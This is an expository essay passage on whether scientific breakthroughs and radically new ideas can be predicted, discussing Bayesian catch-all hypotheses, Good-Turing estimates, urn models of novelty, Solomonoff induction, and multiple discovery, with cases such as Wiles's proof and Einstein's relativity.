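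It is natural to call Conway ignorant of Wiles's plans, and only slightly odd to call a geometer ignorant of a consequence of her own axioms. It is odder to call someone ignorant when she lacks the concept she would need to ask the question. Removing her ignorance may also mean giving her the breakthrough itself. A Stone Age forecaster's model couldn't give a high probability to people using wheels, described as wheels, unless it already included the concept of a wheel. In that case, the ignorance argument has the same consequence as MacIntyre's, that the better-informed predictor already has the idea.

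More data can't help a forecaster assess a hypothesis that nobody has formulated, but the concept needed to formulate it is sometimes available before the breakthrough. Once Frey and Ribet had linked Fermat's Last Theorem to modularity, a number theorist could give some probability to a proof by that route without having the proof. So when someone blames a surprise on a missing concept, we should ask whether the concept was the breakthrough itself or only led to it.

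### Chance, chaos and processes with no shortcut

The strong form of step 3 implies that a predictor who has all the concepts she needs would never be surprised, given enough facts and computing power.

Chance events are the most direct counterexample. Boden calls an event absolutely unpredictable if no laws or prior conditions determine it, and according to quantum physics some events are like that. If a radioactive atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying within the hour, the best possible model assigns that probability, and either outcome has a surprisal of 1 bit. The surprise is still relative to a model, as step 1 requires, but a better model can't remove it. Physicists can, however, predict very accurately how many atoms in a large lump will decay.

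Albert Einstein hoped that a deeper theory would restore determinism. Boden reports a proof from the 1960s that no one can complete quantum theory by adding hidden causes that obey non-statistical laws. John Bell's 1964 theorem is narrower, ruling out hidden causes that act only locally. David Bohm had already produced a deterministic version of quantum mechanics in 1952 that makes the same experimental predictions as the standard theory. But even in Bohm's version, observers can't learn enough about the hidden positions of particles to predict outcomes better than the standard probabilities allow. Physicists can therefore disagree about whether the world is deterministic while agreeing that nobody inside it can predict when a particular atom will decay.

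Chaos makes prediction difficult even where chance plays no part. Boden describes a physicist who was modelling the weather on a computer in 1961. He wanted to repeat part of the previous day's run, so he typed in a figure from the printout, 0.506. The computer had originally used 0.506127. After a few cycles the new curve began to drift from the old one, and soon they looked nothing like each other, although the same equations had produced both.

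A very simple rule behaves in the same way. It doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops anything before the decimal point, and repeats. Any error in the starting number doubles at every step, so an error of 0.000127 exceeds one half after twelve steps, by which time the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting number ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

Whether a chaotic system is unpredictable in principle depends on the predictor. Laplace's intelligence could predict it because it knows every digit of the system's initial state. A predictor limited to any fixed number of digits, as every human forecaster is, would eventually fail, however fast it calculated.

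Nobody has shown that chaos matters much to creative thought. In 2004, Boden considered the evidence flimsy and doubted that chaos could explain creativity even if it occurs in the brain. A composer working in tonal harmony, or a chemist working out which atoms can bond, needs stable rules to tell a good idea from a bad one. Researchers have also found patterns in chaotic systems, such as regular oscillations that appear and break down in a predictable order. A forecaster who can't predict a particular thought might still predict the sort of thoughts a person will have.

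The last obstacle is computational irreducibility. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term in the 1980s for processes whose outcome can be found only by running them. His favourite examples use a row of black and white cells that update together at each step, according to the colours of their neighbours. Under a rule he numbered 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the row starts with a single black cell, we can work out the colour of any cell after a million steps by comparing two binary numbers of about twenty digits, without running the steps.

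Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions held at the previous step: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. Starting again from a single black cell, the colours of the middle cell form a sequence that looks random. When Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 for settling whether finding the millionth colour takes about a million steps, nobody had found a quicker way or proved that there was none. Irreducibility is much easier to suspect than to establish, and nobody has come close to establishing it for a human mind.

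Irreducibility also limits prediction less than it seems to. A predictor can't skip steps, but she can compute them faster than the process takes them. If a row of cells following Rule 30 updates once a second, a laptop can compute a day's worth of updates in a morning. A forecaster who can't run the rule at all can still give each colour a probability of 1/2, since black and white have appeared about equally often.

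According to Gaut and Kieran's *Philosophising About Creativity* (2018), R. G. Collingwood and Monroe Beardsley held a similar view of creative work, that nobody can fully anticipate the result of a creative process until it is complete. Other philosophers reply that creators often have goals that constrain their decisions from the start. Wiles illustrates both views, since he had a fixed goal but not a fixed route. But Collingwood and Beardsley's claim is most plausible for the creator, because an observer with a faster copy of the process could see the result first.

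### Simulating Einstein in 1905

Einstein's paper on special relativity reached the journal *Annalen der Physik* on 30 June 1905. In a well-known thought experiment, an observer has a complete physical description of Einstein's brain on 1 January of that year and a machine that can run it forward at ten times normal speed. The machine must also simulate the patent office in Bern, whatever Einstein was reading, and his friend Michele Besso. Einstein later recalled that a conversation with Besso had led him to the solution about five weeks before he finished the paper. The simulated Einstein finishes his paper before the end of January.

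The operator can now predict who will produce the theory, when, by what route and in what words. She has predicted the full content of a radically new idea five months before Einstein submits it.

But by then the idea is no longer new to the world, because the simulated Einstein had it in January. Boden considers a psychologist or a program that predicts a composer's next symphony. She concludes that the composer would be just as creative psychologically, but the historical creativity would belong to the predictor. In the Einstein case, the historical creativity seems to belong to the simulated Einstein, since the operator may know no physics.

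A second machine could have predicted in December that the first would print out relativity in January by simulating it, but then relativity would have appeared in the second machine first. Adding more machines would move the first appearance earlier, but none of them would predict it.

Part of this counts against Popper, because the operator has used physics and computation to predict what the physicists of 1905 will learn. If the world is deterministic, creativity does not exempt a physicist's brain from such prediction. But Popper extended his claim to societies of predictors. If the machine belongs to the society, then the society did not predict relativity, but only acquired the theory in January instead of June.

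So both sides can accept the story. Someone with the machine could have predicted relativity before Einstein thought of it, as the ignorance argument says, but the machine would have had to think of it first, as Popper would insist. They still disagree about which point matters. For most purposes that depends on whether the forecaster has such a machine, and in 1905 the only known process that could produce Einstein's paper was Einstein himself.

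The case is harder for MacIntyre if the operator seals the printout in an envelope without reading it and bets that Einstein will send the journal exactly this text. If simulated brains can think, then the simulated Einstein had the idea first. Some philosophers believe that simulated thinking is not thinking, just as a simulated storm is not wet. If they are right, nobody has had the idea in January, even though the envelope contains a complete and accurate statement of it. MacIntyre could say that an unread text is not a prediction, but the bet is a prediction. It specifies the paper word for word, and the operator who makes it does not know what relativity is.

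In practice a single run would show only one thing Einstein might have done, because of chance and chaos. The operator would do better to run the machine 1,000 times from slightly different starting points. If, say, 600 runs arrived at relativity by the end of the year, she would put the probability of that at 60 per cent. Those runs might reach the same equations by very different routes, in which case the content of the theory would be more predictable than the path to it.

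A predictor might also not need any information about the discoverer's brain. A physicist in 1904 who wanted to know what Einstein would discover could have ignored him and worked on electrodynamics. If she succeeded before he did, she could state his theory first because she would have discovered it herself.

### Explaining an idea without predicting it

Some philosophers go further than Popper and claim that nobody can explain a creative idea even after it has occurred. In *An experiential account of creativity*, Nanay lists Carl Hausman and Ian Jarvie among those who deny that creativity has a psychological explanation. According to Nanay, Jarvie argues that each creative act is unique, so no one type of mental process could be responsible for all of them.

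Hausman worries that a causal explanation would show that the new thing was already implicit in what came before, and so was not really new. This worry assumes that we could have predicted anything we can explain, and that nothing predictable is really new.

Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) gives some support to the first assumption. Hempel held that deductive explanation and deductive prediction have the same structure, since in both we derive the event from general laws and particular facts. They differ mainly in whether we already know the event has happened. If all explanation worked this way, anyone who could explain relativity could have predicted it from the same laws and facts.

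The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked this view in a 1959 article on evolutionary theory. One of his examples was paresis, a form of paralysis that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them. A doctor who knows that a patient has syphilis should predict that he won't get paresis. If he does get it, she can explain it by the syphilis. Hempel answered that such an explanation is incomplete, because it doesn't show why this patient fell ill when most of the others didn't. That is fair, but nearly all historians' explanations of discoveries are incomplete in this way. We can explain Wiles's interest in Fermat's theorem by Ribet's result, although most number theorists who heard about the result did not then spend seven years working on the theorem.

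Boden agrees with Scriven that explanation doesn't require prediction. Darwin didn't try to predict which new species would arise, she points out, but he explained how species could evolve at all. She thinks a science of creativity should likewise explain how new ideas are possible. She also argues that a predictable idea can be new, since a symphony that someone predicted would still be new to its composer.

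Jarvie's argument is weaker than it looks, because every hurricane is also unique, yet meteorologists can explain hurricanes by what they have in common. Nanay accepts that creative thoughts may share no distinctive mechanism, and compares them with being in love. But each creative thought still consists of neurons firing, and it can have causes even if no general theory covers all creative thoughts.

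A breakthrough doesn't have to come from a creative thought. Charles Goodyear is said to have dropped one substance after another into liquid rubber, including cream cheese, until he tried sulphur and discovered vulcanization. Nanay points out that if Goodyear lined up everything in his laboratory and worked along the row, his discovery was mechanical. An observer who could see the row could then have predicted when he would reach the sulphur, though she would have needed some chemistry to predict what it would do to the rubber.

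If Scriven is right to separate explanation from prediction, a good explanation of a breakthrough gives forecasters no evidence that someone should have seen it coming. Historians can usually tell a convincing story afterward, and the story makes the breakthrough look predictable. The story of Ribet, Flach and the abandoned Iwasawa approach explains Wiles's proof very well, but nobody could have told it in 1990.

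An explanation can still support conditional forecasts. Scriven allowed that a biologist who can't predict a flood can say which animals would be likely to survive one. Similarly, a number theorist in 1985 who could not predict Ribet's proof could have said that if somebody linked Fermat's theorem to the modularity conjecture, other mathematicians would have a new reason to work on the conjecture. Wiles started work on it in 1986.

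## Giving probability to ideas nobody has had

A forecaster may lack facts, reasoning or concepts, and lacking a concept does the most harm to the usual method of learning from evidence, Bayes's rule. The rule starts with a list of hypotheses, each with a prior probability and a likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The forecaster updates by multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If a hypothesis isn't on the list, she has nothing to multiply, so no amount of evidence can make her believe it.

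Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes in a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of that is 1 in 10 billion for a clean kitchen and 1 in 3,125 for a dirty one. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, she is now more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the kitchen is dirty. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. Until she thought of this, more positive tests would only have made her surer that the kitchen was dirty.

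### Something else

The obvious fix is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses. Statisticians call this a catch-all hypothesis. Barnard's *The "catch-all" factor* (2015) reprints a 1962 discussion in which the American statistician Leonard Savage recommended one. His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point assumes that californium has one, but it might turn to vapour without melting, or behave like glass. A catch-all leaves room for such possibilities. Savage thought it workable as long as you could honestly call "something else" rather improbable.

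George Barnard, a British statistician, asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which nobody can answer. Dennis Lindley replied that he could give the unnamed hypotheses a small prior, ε, and treat his other probabilities as conditional on nothing new turning up. Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

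The likelihood of a catch-all is the average of the likelihoods of the hypotheses it contains, weighted by how probable each one is. A predictor can't calculate it without a list of those hypotheses, which she doesn't have. Suppose the inspector gives 5 per cent to "something else" and splits the rest equally between a clean kitchen and a dirty one. If her five positive tests have an average probability of 1 in 100,000 under the unnamed hypotheses, she ends up 99.7 per cent sure that the kitchen is dirty. If the positive tests are certain under those hypotheses, she ends up 0.3 per cent sure, even though the evidence and her priors are the same.

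The philosopher Wesley Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, calls this likelihood intractable. The catch-all includes brilliant discoveries that scientists have yet to make, so estimating its likelihood would mean guessing the future history of science. A forecaster of breakthroughs is even worse off than Salmon's scientist, because that history is what she is trying to predict.

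Salmon avoids the problem by comparing two named theories by the ratio of their probabilities. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which contains the catch-all, so the catch-all cancels. But the ratio shows only which of the two theories is more probable. In the 1830s physicists were choosing between a wave theory and a particle theory of light. Neither could explain why certain gases remove very narrow bands of colour from sunlight, a phenomenon David Brewster had discovered. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong. A physicist who compared only the two theories could have correctly preferred waves without suspecting that explaining the missing bands would require quantum theory.

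### Unconceived alternatives

Savage expected "something else" to have a small prior. Salmon reports the opposite advice from the philosopher Abner Shimony, who thought it should be fairly high because experience shows how difficult science is. Kyle Stanford, another American philosopher, based a whole argument on that experience in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006):

1. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by ruling out its rivals.
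2. This works only if they have thought of all the serious rivals.
3. In the past, they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the available evidence supported about equally well.
4. So there are probably serious rivals to today's theories that nobody has thought of.
5. So we should use today's fundamental theories as instruments without believing that they are true.

Votsis, reviewing the book, presents step 3 as its central claim about history. One of Stanford's cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, in which every part of the body sheds particles that collect in the reproductive organs. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered an alternative, that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* connects the argument to probability: if we expect that plausible rivals exist which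 nobody has conceived, ruling out the known ones can't justify a high probability for the remaining theory.

Step 4 assumes that science will go on as it has. A critic can object that many more scientists now search for alternatives, or that the successful parts of old theories usually survive in new ones, as the equations for the reflection of light did when physicists abandoned the ether. These objections count against step 5 more than step 4, because we could believe much of current physics and still expect somebody to replace part of it.

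Step 4 is itself a forecast. Stanford predicts theories that nobody can yet state, based on how often such theories have appeared before. Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments don't rule this out, because Stanford doesn't say what the theories will be.

### Making room for a new theory

Wenmackers and Romeijn call their proposal open-minded Bayesianism. They represent the catch-all's prior and likelihood by symbols, without assigning them numbers. Someone who thinks of a new theory separates it from the catch-all, gives it a prior as if it had been on the list all along, and works out how probable it makes the evidence already collected. The ratios among the older hypotheses' probabilities don't change.

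If the inspector gives equal priors to all three of her hypotheses, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. The probability of a dirty kitchen, among the hypotheses she has listed, falls to about 0.03 per cent. Even if she initially thought a dirty kitchen was a thousand times as probable as contaminated strips, contaminated strips would now be about three times as probable as a dirty kitchen.

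However, she chooses this prior after seeing the results, which makes it easy to favour any theory that fits them. Ordinary Bayesians are guaranteed that their predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis if it is on their list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the scheme loses this guarantee, because an endless supply of false theories, each tailored to past data, can prevent the agreement. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by limiting how much a new theory can gain from old evidence.

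The inspector can use open-minded Bayesianism once she has thought of contaminated strips, but it doesn't help her think of them. Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to introduce a new theory outside their model, though they mention a warning sign. When the evidence is much more surprising than expected under every listed hypothesis, the list is probably missing something. Five positive tests were improbable even for a dirty kitchen, with a surprisal of about 11.6 bits, whereas five dishes from a dirty kitchen should produce only about 3.6 bits on average. A lottery draw also has a high surprisal, but no higher than expected under the best model. An inspector who noticed the excess surprisal in her tests could predict that she would need a new hypothesis before she had one.

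### Counting the kinds that occur once

There is also a way to estimate the probability of something new from past records. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while working on German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. (Good also took part in the 1962 discussion, where he advised Barnard to make a conditional bet.)

Suppose a historian sorts 200 past discoveries into kinds and finds 30 kinds that occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next discovery will be of a new kind is 30/200, or 15 per cent.

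We can see why by writing each discovery on a card, shuffling the 200 cards and turning over 199. The last card shows a new kind only if no other card shows the same kind, which is true of 30 of the 200. The chance that the last card shows a new kind is therefore exactly 30/200. The estimate treats the next discovery as one more card from the same source.

This gives Lindley's ε a value based on evidence. But the 15 per cent covers all the unseen kinds together, and the count gives no way to divide it among them. We therefore can't use the count to predict which new kind will turn up, or whether it will matter.

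The estimate also depends on how the historian sorts the cards. It is zero if she uses ten broad fields with many discoveries in each, because no kind occurs only once, and 100 per cent if she counts every discovery as its own kind. Like MacIntyre's argument, the Good-Turing estimate needs a standard for how new a concept must be to count as radically new.

Shuffling the cards also assumes that their order carries no information. This is doubtful for discoveries, since Ribet's proof had to come before Wiles's.

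### An urn that gains new colours

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Whenever someone takes such a step, further things come within reach. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned this idea into a model that they could compare with data. It works as follows:

1. Start with an urn containing N₀ balls, each of a different colour.
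2. Draw a ball at random and write down its colour.
3. Put it back with ρ more balls of the same colour, so that colours already drawn become more likely to come up again.
4. If the colour has never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls, each of a brand-new colour.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose an urn holds three balls of different colours, with ρ = 4 and ν = 2. The first draw, say red, is always new. We put the ball back with four more red balls and three balls in new colours. The urn now holds ten balls, five of them in colours nobody has drawn, so the chance of drawing another new colour is 50 per cent. If we draw red again, we add four more red balls and the chance falls to 5/14, or 36 per cent. If we instead draw a new colour, say blue, we add four blue balls and three balls in new colours, and the chance falls only to 7/17, or 41 per cent.

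Let D be the number of different colours drawn after N draws. Each novelty uses up one undrawn colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn always contains N₀ + νD undrawn colours. If ν is smaller than ρ, the urn eventually holds about ρN balls. The chance that the next draw is a new colour is then about νD/ρN, so D grows in proportion to N^(ν/ρ), and novelties keep coming but become rarer. In the example the exponent is 1/2, so a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours. If ν is larger than ρ, D grows in proportion to N, and a steady share of draws produces new colours.

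New colours also appear in an older model, Hoppe's urn, but one novelty doesn't make another more likely. The number of colours there grows only logarithmically, according to *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017). Multiplying the number of draws by 100 then adds a fixed number of colours instead of multiplying the number of colours by ten.

Tria and colleagues studied words in texts, edits to Wikipedia pages, tags that website users gave to photographs or bookmarks, and the songs and artists in people's listening histories. In all four, the number of distinct items grew as a power of the total number of items, with an exponent below 1.

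That is only weak evidence that one novelty triggers another. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) describes an exchangeable variant of the urn, in which every ordering of the same draws is equally probable. The exponent stays the same, so power-law growth can occur even when the order of events carries no information.

Better evidence comes from timing. Tria and colleagues grouped related items, such as songs by the same writer, and found that they occurred closer together than in shuffled data. The basic urn doesn't reproduce this clustering. The researchers then reproduced it by giving related colours a common label and making each draw favour colours related to the last one. But they added the labels to account for the clustering, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

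*Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that draws from the urn with triggering are generally not exchangeable, which undermines the card argument for Good-Turing. In the example with ρ = 4, a colour has five balls as soon as somebody draws it, so it tends to come up again quickly and stop being a one-off. A calculation using averages puts the Good-Turing estimate, in the long run, at about four-sevenths of the true chance of a new colour. A forecaster who counted one-offs in a field where new ideas catch on this quickly would expect too few novelties.

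Most of the novelties in these data are far smaller than breakthroughs. A song counted as new if that listener had not played it before, and most new songs change nothing for anyone else. Tria and colleagues call the extension to technology and biology speculation. Time in the model is measured in draws, so predicting a date would require knowing how many draws people make in a year. The model also doesn't identify the new colours, since a programmer can add colour 4,017 to the urn without deciding what it stands for.

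### A prior over every computable hypothesis

Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, proposed a prior in the 1960s that seems to need no catch-all, because it includes every hypothesis a computer could run. Write the data as a string x of 0s and 1s. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the prior as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum is over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1024, and each extra bit halves the contribution. To predict the next digit, we divide the value of M for the longer string by its value for the string so far.

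If a hypothesis in such a mixture has prior weight w, the mixture's total surprisal can exceed that hypothesis's own by at most −log₂ w bits, however much data arrives (Sterkenburg 2026, *Solomonoff induction*). For a theory with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the difference is at most 100 bits, even over a billion observations. So a theory that no human has thought of can have a probability from the beginning, and the predictor will eventually predict almost as well as someone who knew the theory all along.

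*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that the computable hypotheses include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes nature is computable, which is hard to evaluate.

A more serious difficulty is that no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published the essential argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next digit to be the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor's surprisal is then at least 1 bit at every step. Yet a computer can generate the whole sequence using the predictor's program and a few extra lines of code, so no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Since Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable pattern, it isn't computable.

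We can approximate it by running more and more programs for longer and longer. But a forecaster has to stop at some point, and Sterkenburg points out that any computable rule for stopping turns the approximation into a computable predictor, which Putnam's argument defeats. The weights also depend on the programming language. For a given string, two suitable languages can give probabilities that differ by any factor.

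Defenders of the ignorance argument need to show that an idea nobody has had can be given a probability without contradiction, and Solomonoff's prior shows this. In 1900 it would have given some weight to a program that calculated orbits according to general relativity. But predicting that physicists would discover the theory would have required programs that generated the history of physics, including what the physicists wrote. Running such a program would raise the same question as simulating Einstein.

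No person or machine can be Solomonoff's predictor, which supports Popper's side. Someone who says that a better model would have foreseen a breakthrough must therefore mean a model that people can use, and every such model will fail on some computable pattern. But Putnam constructs a different sequence to defeat each predictor, much as the voter defeats the computer by reading its printout, and another predictor could easily learn that sequence. His argument doesn't show that the history of ideas is a sequence that defeats our models.

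### Possibilities nobody can list

Kauffman himself draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the adjacent possible than the urn model suggests. In *Investigations* (2000) and later work, he argues that nobody can state in advance all the possibilities open to living things or to an economy. One of his examples is the swim bladder, which keeps a fish at a chosen depth and which he traces to the lungs of earlier fish. Another is the screwdriver, which can also open a tin of paint, prop up a window or spear a fish. His argument runs roughly as follows:

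1. An object or organ has indefinitely many possible uses, depending on its surroundings.
2. No procedure can list all these uses in advance.
3. Evolution and inventors keep finding new uses, which make further things possible.
4. To assign probabilities, we need a list of the possible outcomes.
5. So we can't assign probabilities to what evolution or inventors will produce.

Step 4 requires too much. A forecaster can estimate the probability that someone will patent a new use for a screwdriver this year without listing the uses, based on the number of such patents granted in earlier years. Good-Turing estimates and the urn model work the same way. Kauffman could answer that they predict only how often something new will appear, and that the colours in the urn are placeholders. That is true, but then his conclusion should cover only predictions of what will appear.

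Step 2 is also less clear than it looks. A computer could list every English text of up to a million characters, which would include a description of every use that anyone will ever describe within that length. But it would also need a way to pick out the descriptions of things that work. In mathematics it has one, because it can check a formal proof mechanically. It can even list everything that follows in one step from a given set of theorems under fixed rules. A chemist with a fixed set of reaction rules can do much the same for molecules. But for a new use of a screwdriver, or a new organ, the only test may be to try it in surroundings that don't exist yet. Kauffman's claim is therefore much stronger for technology and biology than for mathematics.

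The adjacent possible can also help with dates by ruling out some that are too early. Tria and colleagues give the example of sharing videos online, which was not possible when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. At that speed, a ten-megabyte clip takes more than an hour and a half to download. A forecaster in the early 1990s could not have listed everything people would do with online video, but could have worked out that few people would use it until connections became much faster.

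## What the history of science and invention shows

Slow connections ruled out online video before a certain date, but once everything an invention needs is in place, somebody may be likely to produce it. The main historical evidence for this is simultaneous discovery, when two or more people independently make the same discovery at about the same time. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, gives some famous examples. Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by a few hours in 1876. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s.

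### Discoveries made more than once

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions with more than one independent author. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Their list includes calculus, natural selection, and sunspots, which four men reported in 1611, soon after telescopes came into use. The argument for inevitability runs roughly as follows:

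1. People working independently have often made the same discovery.
2. They had different minds, but they shared much of the same knowledge, tools and problems.
3. So what they shared explains the discovery better than any one person's mind does.
4. So once the knowledge, tools and problems are in place, somebody will make the discovery.

The list supports step 3 most strongly for inventions that combine existing parts. Kelly quotes Ogburn and Thomas on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Trains and electric motors already existed, so a forecaster could have described an electric railway before anyone built one. It is harder to argue that the wheel was inevitable, because people may have invented it only once.

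The American sociologist Robert K. Merton made the boldest version of the claim in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his view that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning discoveries made more than once. On this view, only singletons, the discoveries made once, need a special explanation. One of his examples is the English chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished, so that other scientists made them again.

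According to *Multiple Discovery* (2026), Merton's critics complain that his theory doesn't account for singletons. Merton answered that scientists usually drop a problem when they read that somebody else has solved it, so many singletons could be multiples that publication cut short. This must be true of some singletons, but if Merton explains every singleton this way, no historical record could be evidence against his theory.

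Step 4 is the weak step because, to know that a discovery was bound to happen, we would have to know how often people failed in similar conditions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) conceded that historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others worked on it without success.

### Whether it was the same discovery

Some of the discoveries on the list were made many years apart. Ogburn and Thomas date the inverse-square law of gravitation to 1666 for Isaac Newton and 1684 for Edmond Halley. They credit a theorem about hexagons to Blaise Pascal in 1639, Colin Maclaurin in about 1720 and Friedrich Bessel in 1820. The hexagon theorem shows that several people could find the same result, but such cases would not have helped a forecaster in 1640 judge whether the next person would find it in one year or in eighty.

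The cases also differ in how similar the discoverers' contributions were. Ogburn and Thomas left out the circulation of the blood because they thought Andrea Cesalpino's contribution too different from William Harvey's. But they included the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Pierre-Simon Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail than Kant had.

The best-known dispute is over the conservation of energy. Ogburn and Thomas credit it to five people in the 1840s. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn studied twelve people who had grasped parts of the idea between about 1830 and 1850, and he concluded that hardly any two of them had said the same thing. Julius Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, started by noticing that sailors' blood was unusually red in the tropics. James Joule measured how much a falling weight warmed water by stirring it. Physicists could not see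 that both men had been describing one principle until others had stated it in general terms.

Multiples are easy to find when a historian describes discoveries broadly. Several people invented "the steamboat", but no two of them built the same boat. She faced the same choice of how finely to sort discoveries when making the Good-Turing estimate, and the answer depended on it. Simultaneous discovery is therefore evidence that a forecaster could have predicted the broad idea, but it is little evidence that anyone could have predicted the exact content.

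The route to a discovery is even harder to predict. Mayer and Joule reached related conclusions, Mayer from a medical observation and Joule from a laboratory measurement. Someone who had correctly predicted the conclusion would still have had to guess which kind of evidence would lead to it.

### Multiples without inevitability

The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed in the late 1970s that chance alone can produce many multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more people. Suppose ten scientists work independently on a problem, and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it. On average, one will succeed. But the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and the chance that two or more succeed is 26 per cent.

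If there are many scientists and each has a small chance, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. The probability that exactly k people make the discovery is

P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!,

where μ is the average number of discoverers per idea. When μ is 1, 37 per cent of the available ideas find no discoverer, 37 per cent find one and 26 per cent find two or more. So a world in which more than a third of possible discoveries never happen can still fill a long list of multiples.

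The historian Derek de Solla Price had already compared this distribution with 264 multiples that Merton had collected. The comparison is easy because a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 gives almost exactly 264 multiples per 1,000 ideas.

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 ideas | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
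| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.6 | 11 |

The model fits the data well for discoveries with up to four discoverers, but badly for those with six or more. Eleven discoveries had at least six discoverers, while the model predicts fewer than one. The most likely reason is that μ varies, because some problems attract many more capable people than others. Historians may also search harder for rival claimants to famous inventions.

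Nobody can check the 368 in the first row, because it counts ideas that no one has had. It is extrapolated from the other rows and could be badly wrong if μ varies a lot. Publication also distorts the count by stopping people who would have succeeded later, so the true μ may be higher than the multiples suggest. Simonton's model therefore shows only that multiples are compatible with a third of possible discoveries going unmade, not that this many do.

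The model also puts a number on how inevitable a discovery is. The chance that at least one person makes it is 1 − e^(−μ), which is 63 per cent when μ is 1, 95 per cent when μ is 3 and over 99 per cent when μ is 5. To predict whether a discovery will happen, a forecaster needs to estimate how many people are looking for it and how likely each of them is to succeed.

Merton pointed out that officials who want to avoid "wasteful duplication" may fund only one or two teams to work on a problem, and that a solution may then no longer be inevitable. If thirty scientists each have an independent 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, the probability that at least one succeeds is 96 per cent. With ten scientists it is 65 per cent, and with two it is 19 per cent.

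He also used multiples to explain genius. In his view, a great scientist makes discoveries that others would eventually have made, but it would have taken many people to make them all. He found that Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 multiples with 30 other scientists. In Simonton's terms, somebody with a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem is as likely to succeed as a group of six or seven people with a 10 per cent chance each. On this account, Kelvin mattered, but physics would have managed without him, though more slowly.

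### Two theories of relativity

Einstein's two theories of relativity are a useful comparison because the same man produced both, ten years apart, and only one had close rivals.

Several physicists arrived at parts of special relativity at about the same time. In 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published almost the same equations as Einstein's for how lengths and times differ between observers moving relative to each other. Henri Poincaré corrected them in a paper he presented in Paris on 5 June 1905, twenty-five days before the journal received Einstein's paper. Poincaré had also stated the principle of relativity and discussed how to synchronise distant clocks. But he and Lorentz kept the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, whereas Einstein treated it as unnecessary and derived the theory from two postulates. Whether special relativity counts as a multiple discovery,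 one made independently by more than one person, depends on whether we mean the equations or Einstein's interpretation of them.

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, had much less competition. Only a handful of physicists were working on new ones, and most were trying something quite different. Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that a falling man doesn't feel his own weight, and finished in November 1915. The mathematician David Hilbert obtained closely related equations the same month, but he had heard Einstein lecture on the theory that summer, so this wasn't an independent discovery. Einstein later recalled that Max Planck had advised him against the project, saying that he wouldn't succeed and that nobody would believe him if he did.

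According to his collaborator Leopold Infeld, Einstein drew the same contrast. He thought someone else would soon have found special relativity, but he doubted that anyone would have found the general theory even by the 1930s.

We can put this in Simonton's terms, with invented numbers. If μ was 3 for special relativity over the following decade, physicists had a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If μ was 0.3 for general relativity, they had a 26 per cent chance. The historical record can't confirm the second number, because after 1915 no one had any reason to look for a theory that Einstein had already published. Richard Feynman and others later derived Einstein's equations in a completely different way, from the quantum theory of particles. This suggests that physicists would eventually have found general relativity without Einstein, although Feynman knew what answer he was looking for.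 Researchers who ask language models to rediscover relativity face the same difficulty.

### Terman's gifted children

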